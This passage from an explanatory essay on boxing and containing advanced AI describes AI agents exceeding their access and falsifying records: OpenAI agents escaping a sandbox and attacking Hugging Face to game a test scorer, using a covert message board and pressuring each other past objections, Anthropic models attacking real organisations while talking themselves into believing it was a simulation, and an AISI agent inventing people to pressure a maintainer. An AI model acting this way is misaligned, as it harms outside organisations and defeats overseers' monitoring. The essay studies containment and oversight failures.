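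RAND argues that the builders have to block only a middle range of the vibrations that travel through solid matter, because very slow ones can't carry enough bits in the time available and very fast ones take more energy than the operator can produce. Neutrinos and muons, two kinds of subatomic particle, would still pass through the walls, and in theory the operator could signal by blocking some of them.

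If the design works, it limits a superintelligence as strictly as it limits a weak model. But an AI that can release only 1,000 bits can still choose the 1,000 that suit it best. The limit also applies only during the session, and the operator can leave remembering what the AI said.

Some parts of a box do depend on secrets, such as the code that opens the door or reconnects the network. Operators can protect that code with the same guarantee as Alice's message, provided the people who know it don't reveal it.

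### Approval by several people

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels" because an attacker can bypass a security protocol by manipulating the people who operate it. They argue that persuasion is never certain to succeed, and that an AI that depends on it risks discovery. They would require several people to authorise an action, or divide a secret among them, rather than rely on a single gatekeeper as the AI-box experiments did.

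A laboratory can use the arithmetic of the one-time pad to split a secret between people. Suppose the release code is 101. The laboratory gives Carol a random string, 011, and gives Dave 110, which is the code encrypted with Carol's string. Neither string reveals anything about the code on its own, so an AI that wins Carol over still can't open the box without Dave. To split the code among three people, the laboratory can give two of them random strings and choose the third person's string so that all three together produce the code.

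If an AI can persuade each of three people 20% of the time, and their decisions are independent, it persuades all three 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the time, or 0.8%. If every argument works on all of them or on none, it persuades all three 20% of the time. Even an occasional shared weakness matters, as it does for Turchin's layers. If the AI has an argument that persuades everybody in 5% of cases, and each person is still persuaded 20% of the time overall, it persuades all three about 5.4% of the time, nearly seven times as often as under independence. Choosing people with different jobs, loyalties and sources of information should help, as should letting them check the AI's evidence separately.

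Detection may protect a laboratory more than the low success rate does. An AI with an independent 0.8% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But if each person who refuses has a 50% chance of reporting the attempt, at least one person would report the first attempt 78% of the time. If the operators shut the AI down after the first report, its overall chance of success falls to about 1%. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's emphasis on exposing an attack therefore makes sense, although a skilled manipulator would try to make its requests look too ordinary to report.

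An approval rule also protects only the actions it covers, so one chemist could still follow the AI's advice alone. Requiring approval every time someone uses that advice would slow the work people built the AI to do.

### Containing an AI or protecting its targets

A post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, replies to the RAND report by distinguishing two places to stop a superintelligence. People can contain it at its source, as the boxes in the earlier sections do, or stop it where it tries to do harm. According to the post, the RAND report takes the second approach, since it aims to protect critical and digital infrastructure in the United States. The story of AIvan fits this reading, because Alice and Bob defend their message without confining AIvan.

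Defending targets has a large advantage over boxing, because good defences protect a power station from every AI, including one that anyone can download and one that obeys a terrorist or a hostile government. If such defences were good enough, one of the main arguments for a pause agreement would be much weaker, because a single careless developer could no longer endanger everyone.

The reply doubts that the safeguards on RAND's list will be good enough, because human attackers have already beaten several of them. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and an attacker can defeat Faraday cages and cryptography, which are also on the list, by manipulating the people who use them. Limits on bandwidth may not help either, because an AI might need to send very little data.

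None of these failures broke a law of physics or mathematics. Stuxnet reached its target computers on USB drives that people plugged in, so the computers were less isolated than their owners had assumed. This is consistent with Vermeer and Heitzenrater's hypothesis, but it also supports Lohn's warning about assumptions. Unless defenders change how people run these safeguards, they can't count on a superintelligence failing where human attackers have succeeded.

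Defenders also have far more to protect than a laboratory with one box. According to the reply, this includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, and self-driving cars that a hacker could turn into weapons, and it is unclear whether people could surround all of these with extra layers of human approval. An AI might also invent a weapon that no existing safeguard addresses. Cryptography would not help, for example, if the AI directed a large object from space at the Earth.

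All this hardening would take time. The RAND report calls for defenders to evaluate their security repeatedly, and according to the reply this could take years, which is too long if AI improves quickly. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also warns that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives, and it leaves open what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligence. A pause could provide some of that time, so even someone who accepts the RAND hypothesis might want one.

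The reply still describes the approach as worth pursuing and the report as strongest on resistance to persuasion. It questions the report's suggestion that several guards in a row can make AIvan's chance of success "vanishingly small", but recommends that governments lengthen the chain of people an AI would have to persuade. It also recommends giving fewer people access to weapons of mass destruction and vital infrastructure. Both measures would also make it harder for human attackers to do harm, so they fit what RAND calls "no regret" investments, which benefit a society whether or not the new risk appears.

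## The July 2026 breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's models got past the company's controls, while Anthropic's test environment had an open internet connection that nobody had noticed. These boxes were in everyday use, unlike Guillotine, which exists only as a design.

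### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But the agents could fetch software packages from an internal company server that was connected to the internet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability.

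OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol itself played a smaller part. The trouble began during training, two months before the public heard of it:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. |
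| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. An internal team notices some of this activity at about the same time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to an ExploitGym test and decide not to stop the test. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI finds signs of a break-in, rebuilds the server and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet. |
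| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing whose AI was responsible. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face. |

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report adds that they took credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code, and that they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

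Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began, when its staff found credentials that matched the ones stolen from Hugging Face.

### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the package server, which they had turned into a message board.

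Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These numbers are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous transcripts, and they say those tools were often unreliable.

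Most of the agents had already got the correct answer to their task by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

The message board was a covert channel, since OpenAI had set up the server to supply software, not to carry messages. Agents used it to pool discoveries that none could have made alone, but it also spread bad decisions. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. If AI agents can talk each other out of their objections this easily, operators should be careful about using one AI to guard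 another.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its scorers and monitors read. If those attempts had succeeded, any tripwire that relied on those logs would have been useless, which is a good argument for an outside ledger like Airlock's.

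### The open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It began checking on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, across three incidents, ended in break-ins at three real organisations.

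An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. The instructions told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the connection open without either company knowing. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had detected anything.

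The review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Each of the three models in the July account reacted differently to signs that its targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
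- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and then entered a security company's systems. Early on, its written reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application, later worked out that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

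Anthropic was cautiously optimistic at first, because the newest model had behaved best, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later revised both judgements. When researchers restarted the research model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. They also edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, and it still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

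The biased reasoning also caused a new Anthropic monitor to miss the Mythos 5 incident in testing. The monitor reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it relied on the model's explanations that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Only the OpenAI case tests the strength of a barrier. The models got past the sandbox's defences using flaws that nobody had known about, which goes beyond the experiment by Marchand and colleagues, who planted documented weaknesses. The Anthropic incidents show what models may do without a box, and how long its absence can go unnoticed. They can't show how strong a sandbox needs to be, because the models were already connected and used only basic hacking methods.

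### A deliberate opening at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which staff had deliberately allowed internet access, so no model had to escape. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who decided which changes to accept. The volunteer, whose job was much like a gatekeeper's, refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. Its staff shut everything down within about an hour of finding the problem, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three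 days. In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### How capable the models were

These models were among the best of mid-2026, and they were very good at hacking. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI says only that its next generation of models, called Astra, may have reached that level.

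The AIs in these breaches were nowhere near superintelligent. The agents at OpenAI got in one another's way, misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, and spent days on an attack that couldn't improve their results, but they still got out. The most capable system that box could contain was therefore well below the level at which most arguments about boxing begin, at least for systems whose strongest skill is hacking.

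OpenAI had planned to contain separate agents, but once the agents could communicate, the sandbox had to contain hundreds working together. Agents were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A test of one agent with limited time to reason would have underestimated what the sandbox had to withstand.

Researchers have published several rates that bear on escape, but they measure very different things:

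| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marchand and colleagues | Runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 escaped a container with a known weakness | 56% |
| METR | Agents in OpenAI's test that used the message board | About 1,200 of tens of thousands |
| Anthropic | Runs that ended in a real break-in, among those that could have reached the internet | 6 of 141,006 |
| AISI | Mythos 5 runs with unauthorised actions on the open internet | 9 of 43 |
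| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol runs with such actions | 1 of 35 |
| Anthropic | Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in a simulated repeat of its incident | About 80% |
| Anthropic | Harmful actions by the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in such simulations | About 30% |

Only the 56% is a rate of escape from a sandbox. The other figures show how often models did something forbidden once they had the opportunity, in tests that differed in difficulty and instructions. Anthropic's six runs come to about one in 23,500, but small risks add up over many runs. Four of the six were repeats of one exercise, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk in the next badly set up exercise.

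Anthropic also searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for escapes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that no model had broken out of the company's own sandboxes to reach outside systems. Models had exploited several configuration mistakes, but without compromising anything outside. This is only mildly encouraging, because most of those models were probably not trying to get out.

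### Whether anyone had tried a serious box

Supporters of boxing can reasonably say that nobody had properly boxed these models. OpenAI's sandboxes were allowed to connect to a server that had internet access, and many of them used the same password for it. The company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In a later experiment, giving the models the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut their tendency to attack other systems by a factor of more than 100.

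Anthropic admits that it depended mostly on one safeguard, the correct setup of the test environment. Neither company used an air gap for these tests. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, summarizes the weakness of ordinary sandboxes as "Containers don't contain".

Critics can answer that OpenAI thought its box was serious. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", and it had tested the sandbox beforehand. Anthropic and Irregular each assumed that the connection was closed. AISI, which advises others on sandboxing, concedes that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. If such well-informed organisations made these mistakes within a few months, others will too.

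The warnings at OpenAI are the critics' best evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the 27 June alert, after which staff let the test continue. After the crash in July, they repaired the server and restarted cybersecurity tests within three days, and the managers in charge of the response didn't understand why the message board mattered. Conitzer's shutdown valve relies on developers to stop when an alarm goes off, but OpenAI carried on with its work after several alarms.

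Anthropic's four incidents all came from environments built by one supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore attributes them to a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not to four independent failures by models. Anthropic can impose stricter rules on its suppliers, which might reassure a supporter of boxing, but a single supplier is also a shared cause of failure, like the flawed chip that could defeat all of Turchin's layers at once.

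Both readings can be true, and they apply to different parts of a box. A stronger barrier would prevent some of these human errors. Anthropic's mistake would have been unlikely behind an air gap, because it's much easier to check that a computer has no network hardware than to check every setting on a connected one. But an air gap wouldn't have made OpenAI's staff take the June alert more seriously. It would also have made their work harder, since OpenAI had connected the package server so that its agents could install the software they needed. The breaches are stronger evidence that competing companies won't choose strict boxes on their own than that strict boxes fail.

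### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It removed the package server from the environment and now runs risky code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors read the model's reasoning in every training run and evaluation that involves tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. That rule would probably have stopped the June test if a monitor had rated the alert as severe.

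OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an action if a model appears to be probing its sandbox or has unexpectedly reached the internet. Outside testers must now seal the sandbox by default and confirm before each evaluation that it is closed. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape before the evaluation, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This resembles Conitzer's nested design, except that people tell the model to escape instead of relying on it to try on its own.

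Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that can't finish its task by legitimate means has more incentive to probe its box for weaknesses. Impossible tasks contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, and at AISI a faulty prompt led some agents to conclude that they couldn't succeed within the rules. In Anthropic's third incident, the model looked for other targets after it failed to reach the intended one.

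Training can make this worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. Developers may therefore be able to make models less likely to try to break out by fixing the training, although Anthropic says it hasn't managed to remove every flawed environment.

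### The regulators' response

The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

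The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the EU's AI Act. But the act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models if the government ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report only certain serious events that happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began during such testing, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

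## Plans that contain AI first and coordinate internationally later

Since competing companies are unlikely to adopt strict boxes voluntarily, some supporters of boxing want governments to intervene. They want strong AI to be contained and studied while countries use the time and the evidence to agree on limits that boxing alone cannot impose. Nathan Helm-Burger has published a fairly detailed plan of this kind. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shares much of the reasoning but does not call for a pause.

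### A government project to study AI in a box

Helm-Burger is an alignment researcher and machine learning engineer who thinks safe, contained testing is the best path to alignment. He would train models on censored data, such as simulations with no mention of humans or computers. A model trained this way would have little information it could use against its operators.

Helm-Burger's *A Path to Human Autonomy* (2024) makes such testing part of a larger plan. The steps that concern boxing are these:

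1. A government nationalises the leading AI companies and puts all their researchers on one project.
2. The project keeps its methods secret, releases no models to the public, and studies strong models in containment.
3. People use general-purpose agents only "up to a safe level of power", with strict controls against escape and sabotage. They rely on narrower tools for other work.
4. The studies produce clear evidence of danger, which gives governments a reason to control AI development worldwide.
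5. Countries inspect one another's computing and biology facilities under treaties. Biology comes in because Helm-Burger also fears that AI will help people make bioweapons.

One of the studies would measure how fast recursive self-improvement runs once it starts. The result would affect what a treaty has to contain, because authorities with days to respond would need different powers from authorities with several months.

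Helm-Burger rejects a pause in which governments only stop large training runs. He thinks large runs are a symptom of progress rather than its main cause. If companies couldn't train bigger models, their researchers would look for better algorithms, and the first run after the pause might produce a model thousands or millions of times more capable. To slow progress, a government would also have to move the researchers and their computers to other work. Helm-Burger prefers a national project, partly because its bureaucracy would slow everyone down.

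Even that would not work for long, because research would continue elsewhere. He thinks nationalisation could gain "a couple of years, maybe even three," which he wants to use to prepare for a future in which ordinary humans can't keep up with AI. His long-term answer is digital people, minds that run on computers but keep human values, who could improve themselves as fast as AI does. Someone who dislikes that goal could still accept the earlier steps, but would need another plan for when the delay ends.

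Helm-Burger also worries about his own first step, because a government with such an AI might gain a decisive advantage over every other country, and a president who controlled it could escape the checks of a democracy. He admits he has no clear plan for who should hold that power. He does not expect treaties to prevent every violation either. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have slowed it but not fully prevented it, and he thinks a similar record with AI would probably not be good enough if any single failure could be catastrophic.

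The fourth step looks the least certain. A secret project would struggle to convince other countries, because they can't examine its evidence closely without learning something about its methods. A rival government might also suspect that the warning was a trick to make it stop. The July breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic are a partial test, because they gave everyone evidence of danger, although from failed boxes rather than careful study. US representatives introduced a bill that month, and the European Commission later questioned both companies, but these responses fell far short of an international agreement.

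### How much capability the box could hold

Helm-Burger's essay doesn't define a safe level of power, but the forum comments under *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* include a more exact answer. One commenter there links the essay as his own, so he must be Helm-Burger. A longer series of comments on boxing and pausing is almost certainly his too, because it makes the same case for nationalising the laboratories and the same objection to a pause on training.

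In these comments, he suggests that people should actually do what they once only discussed and keep AI in a box. He then describes how well he expects containment to work as AI improves:

| Level of AI | What containment can do | If the AI escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that speeds up AI research but can't do all of it | Developers can probably let the public use it through their servers. | People could probably catch it before it improved itself much. |
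| Researcher that reasons at least as well as a typical scientist | A cautious laboratory can hold it and use it, at moderate cost. | It could probably develop into something able to wipe out humanity. |
| Mildly superhuman | A laboratory can hold it only by handicapping it, for example with slower hardware, misleading data or noise in its internal calculations. | It could destroy humanity fairly quickly. |
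| Strongly superhuman | Even testing it at full power is very dangerous. | People have lost. |

Helm-Burger thinks a pause becomes essential somewhere above human level. A commenter who argues with him in favour of pausing says people will need to pause when AI becomes slightly superhuman. Helm-Burger thinks the researcher level is the first at which they could pause safely, because the leading country would probably then be powerful enough to stop everyone else from racing. He concedes that "pause" may be the wrong word for such drastic action. It would differ from a pause agreement because one country would impose it on the others. A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to race harder or sabotage the project.

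The July breaches partly test the first row of the table. Hugging Face found and stopped the agents that had escaped from OpenAI, as Helm-Burger's view would predict. But one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about three months, which would give a model trying to spread plenty of time. A single scale also doesn't show how uneven a system's abilities are. A system that reasons like a typical scientist may be far better than any scientist at hacking, and could then escape a box meant for systems in the second row.

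Other designers set different limits on what a box can contain. Turchin measured ability in human equivalents, and guessed that a box could contain an AI equal to ten people but probably not one equal to more than 1,000. David Dalrymple directs Safeguarded AI, a British programme with £59 million of government funding. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025) describes the programme's basic idea as "a mathematical box that can contain a powerful genie". An AI supervisor would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents.

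Dalrymple considers a middle level of superintelligence that might be too dangerous to connect to the internet or even to talk to, but that people could still contain if they seriously tried. They would use it to develop special-purpose agents with numerical safety guarantees. This could make a box much more useful at that level, but systems above it would still need another solution. None of these limits comes from a test, and it's hard to tell whether Turchin's 1,000 people would count as mildly or strongly superhuman.

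### Suleyman's wider meaning of containment

Suleyman uses "containment" to mean much more than boxing. *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, defines it as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*). A box can contribute to this, as can laws and the habits of engineers.

*Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises the book's ten-part agenda. The agenda begins with a huge research programme on technical safety, audits of what models can do, and control over essential hardware to gain time. It also asks for critics who help build AI, laboratories with motives besides profit, better-informed governments, a culture that admits failure, and a mass public movement. The seventh part is a set of treaties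 to stop the most dangerous abilities from spreading, and the last is a warning not to rely too much on delay. Such treaties would restrict who gets dangerous abilities but might not stop companies from developing them.

In that interview, Suleyman rejected the idea that a model might suddenly get out of its box and deceive people. He thought misaligned AI would become a legitimate concern in eight, ten or twelve years, and that the main danger until then was the spread of powerful AI to too many people. He promised to step back from recursive self-improvement and autonomy when that became necessary. Meanwhile, Inflection, his company at the time, planned to train much larger models, and he argued that others would build them even if he didn't. A commenter objected that only a handful of companies were in the race, so a chief executive who wanted to reduce the risk should at least try to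 arrange a slowdown with the others.

Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* reports that Suleyman wanted governments to license powerful AI, as they do aircraft, and would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than wait. He came closest to naming a threshold for government involvement when he said that companies would welcome it once models were 100 times larger than the best of 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection would reach that size within 18 months, so by his forecast government would need to step in around early 2025.

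Suleyman sounded more worried later that year. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity". Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, and people would still have to deal with hostile groups and reckless amateurs. He had met nobody with a reassuring answer.

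This comes close to an argument for a pause agreement, because if everyone has to succeed forever and nobody knows how, the obvious precaution is to wait. Suleyman writes that people should consider paths away from superintelligence as well as towards it, but the same essay introduces a Microsoft team that will build it. He hopes to make containment easier by limiting the systems' autonomy and designing them for particular fields, such as medicine and energy. That may reduce the danger from Microsoft's own systems, but he accepts that less safe systems might develop faster. He therefore wants companies and governments to coordinate, but he doesn't propose that any of them stop.

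### Microsoft's draft code

LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development* reports that in January 2026 Suleyman urged companies to put safety and containment before full alignment. That order makes sense because operators can restrict a system while they are still unsure what its goals are.

In September, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide the company's models from 2027. According to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must count any violation of the code as a failure. The last rule addresses the kind of behaviour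 seen in the Hugging Face attack.

However, Microsoft plans to use the code in training, which makes it a form of motivation selection, Bostrom's term for shaping a system's goals, rather than a box. If the training fails, the model may ignore the shutdown rule. Microsoft would then need a barrier that works without the model's cooperation, and by Suleyman's order of priorities, that barrier should come first.

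Suleyman told Reuters that the Hugging Face attack was "a warning shot" and that it was time for the laboratories to coordinate. By coordination he meant that companies should disclose to third parties how capable their models are, according to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026). Outsiders could then see when a model was nearing the limit of what its box could contain. Any pause agreement would also need this information, but disclosure alone doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

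Some of his competitors have gone further in public. In June, Chan and O’Brien (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a ‘Pause’ in AI Development* that Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The day before, OpenAI had published a report arguing that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Days before Microsoft released its code, the heads of both companies renewed their calls for the industry to pace itself. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) shows that the industry was far from agreeing on a coordinated slowdown.

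### Whether the limit of a box calls for an agreement

A box's capability limit is the most obvious reason to expect it to need international backing, though it isn't enough to justify a treaty. The box will eventually fail, and Bloom and Multicore write that people don't think it likely that anyone can box a general AI in the long term. But a developer who reaches the limit can stop, and if every developer did so, states would have nothing to agree on.

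The limit becomes an international problem because rivals can carry on with weaker boxes or none. Suleyman calls this a collective action problem: each company gains by taking a risk, but all are worse off if they all take it. Suppose two companies in different countries each earn 10 if both use strict boxes. If one switches to a loose box, it earns 14 and its rival earns 4. If both switch, accidents and competition reduce their earnings to 6 each. Each company earns more with a loose box whatever its rival does, so both switch and earn 6 instead of 10.

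Inspections could change that result. If inspectors catch a loose box half the time, a fine of more than 8 makes cheating unprofitable, because the expected fine exceeds the gain of 4. A national regulator could fine companies at home but not their foreign competitors. Helm-Burger's project has the same weakness, since merging one country's laboratories ends the race between them but not with other countries.

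The example assumes that a strict box heavily burdens its owner, but some protection is much less burdensome. The Airlock prototype slowed an agent's tasks by only 11%, a delay companies might accept without a treaty. However, Airlock doesn't contain the model itself, and the burden should grow as systems become more dangerous. In the forum comments on boxing, Helm-Burger expects that a laboratory might have to handicap a mildly superhuman system until it was no more useful than one at a high human level.

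The owner would then have gained nothing by building the stronger system, and would be very tempted to remove the handicaps. But if every country enforced the handicaps, companies would have little reason to build the stronger system. A treaty that only required strict boxes could therefore work much like a pause above a certain level of capability, and governments might find it easier to accept.

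### What can leak from a contained project

Even a perfect box contains only the system running inside it, not a stolen copy of the model. It also can't stop a researcher from leaving with an idea for a better one. Helm-Burger expects proprietary knowledge to leak eventually, which is one reason he thinks nobody can rely on a long delay.

A laboratory can protect a model more easily than a training method. Even if a connection were so slow that stealing a large model would take three months, it could carry a ten-page description of a cheaper training method in a quarter of a second. A researcher could also remember the method. Helm-Burger's comments suggest that a national project could stop AI experts from leaving the country, even those who refuse to work on it. That would severely restrict people who had done nothing wrong, and they could still tell others what they know.

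International backing helps with a stolen model if states control the large computers needed to run it, but less with methods, because a good enough method might not need large computers. In the same comments, Helm-Burger imagines ten years in which dangerous AI needs less and less computing power, until it fits first in a small data centre, then on a home server, and finally on an ordinary personal computer. To keep a ban working, governments would have to confiscate powerful home computers, block encrypted internet traffic and inspect one another's secret military sites. He doesn't believe they would do this, however frightened they became.

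Another commenter agrees that a ten-year pause would be difficult but thinks even one year would greatly improve humanity's chances. The commenter fears that people will use the impossibility of a permanent pause as an excuse to reject a short one. Leaks limit how long a pause can last, but a stolen method takes time to put into practice, so a pause could still last a year or two.

Contained research also creates new secrets that could leak. The risks Helm-Burger lists for his own plan include discovering much cheaper ways to train AI and producing a model intelligent enough to escape. The plan's study of recursive self-improvement is the clearest source of such secrets, because researchers would have to start the process to time it. Governments would learn from the results how quickly to react, but a competitor could also learn how to start the process.

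*How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* proposes a stricter arrangement. No data would go in while the AI was running, perhaps nothing would come out, and the AI would face only tests chosen beforehand. Its author thinks this would at least slow down a very persuasive system. Researchers would learn less about the AI but would also be less likely to learn how to build a stronger one.

Private companies already do research that could lead to stronger AI, often with looser security than a national project would have. Moving the work into one guarded laboratory could make leaks less likely, as long as the laboratory doesn't speed the work up. An international agreement could go further and forbid the riskiest experiments. But its inspectors would need to know enough about those experiments to recognise them, which would spread some of the knowledge the agreement was meant to contain.

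### Whether a boxed AI could solve alignment first

If boxed AI systems can solve alignment before they become too capable for the box to contain, nobody will need a stronger box, or perhaps even a pause. Helm-Burger suggests in comments that a laboratory could use a boxed system it doesn't trust to create training data and to build realistic simulations with bait to catch deception and escape attempts. The system could also run many fast copies of itself to explore many theories at once, and look for kinds of AI that are safer than today's.

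Yudkowsky and Soares reject this idea on the website of If Anyone Builds It. They think aligning an AI could work in principle, but they see little hope of keeping an unaligned AI in a box and using it for good. A hostile system would have a strong incentive to propose an alignment method with a hidden flaw, especially if its operators planned to use that method on its successor.

How serious this is depends on how much of the AI's work people can check. If the AI finds a way to make another model lie, researchers can test it. If it suggests a training method that reduces cheating, they can measure the effect on a weak model. They can't so easily confirm that the method will still work on a superintelligence, because a failure at that level might be too dangerous to observe. A boxed AI could therefore help with much of alignment research without anyone being able to test the most important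 claim, that its methods will work on a superintelligence.

Another difficulty is that a boxed AI may speed up all AI research, not just alignment research. Suppose that alignment needs ten more years of research at the ordinary pace, and that AI will outgrow the best available box in three. A boxed AI that makes only alignment research five times as fast would cut the ten years to two, which is soon enough. But if it makes all AI research five times as fast, AI will outgrow the box in about seven months, and alignment will still take two years.

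The plan therefore works only if the laboratory uses its AI for alignment while holding back work on stronger systems. Helm-Burger expects some researchers to be tempted to develop stronger systems as fast as possible once AI reaches the researcher level, when the next model may be only a few months away. A laboratory that resists this temptation has in effect paused on its own, and it will need its rivals to pause too unless it has a long enough lead.

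Finding an alignment method wouldn't force anyone to use it. If the method made models cheaper or more reliable, companies would probably adopt it voluntarily. If it made models slower or less capable, developers would resist it as they would a strict box, and countries might still need a treaty to make them use it.

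## MIRI's draft agreement to halt work towards superintelligence

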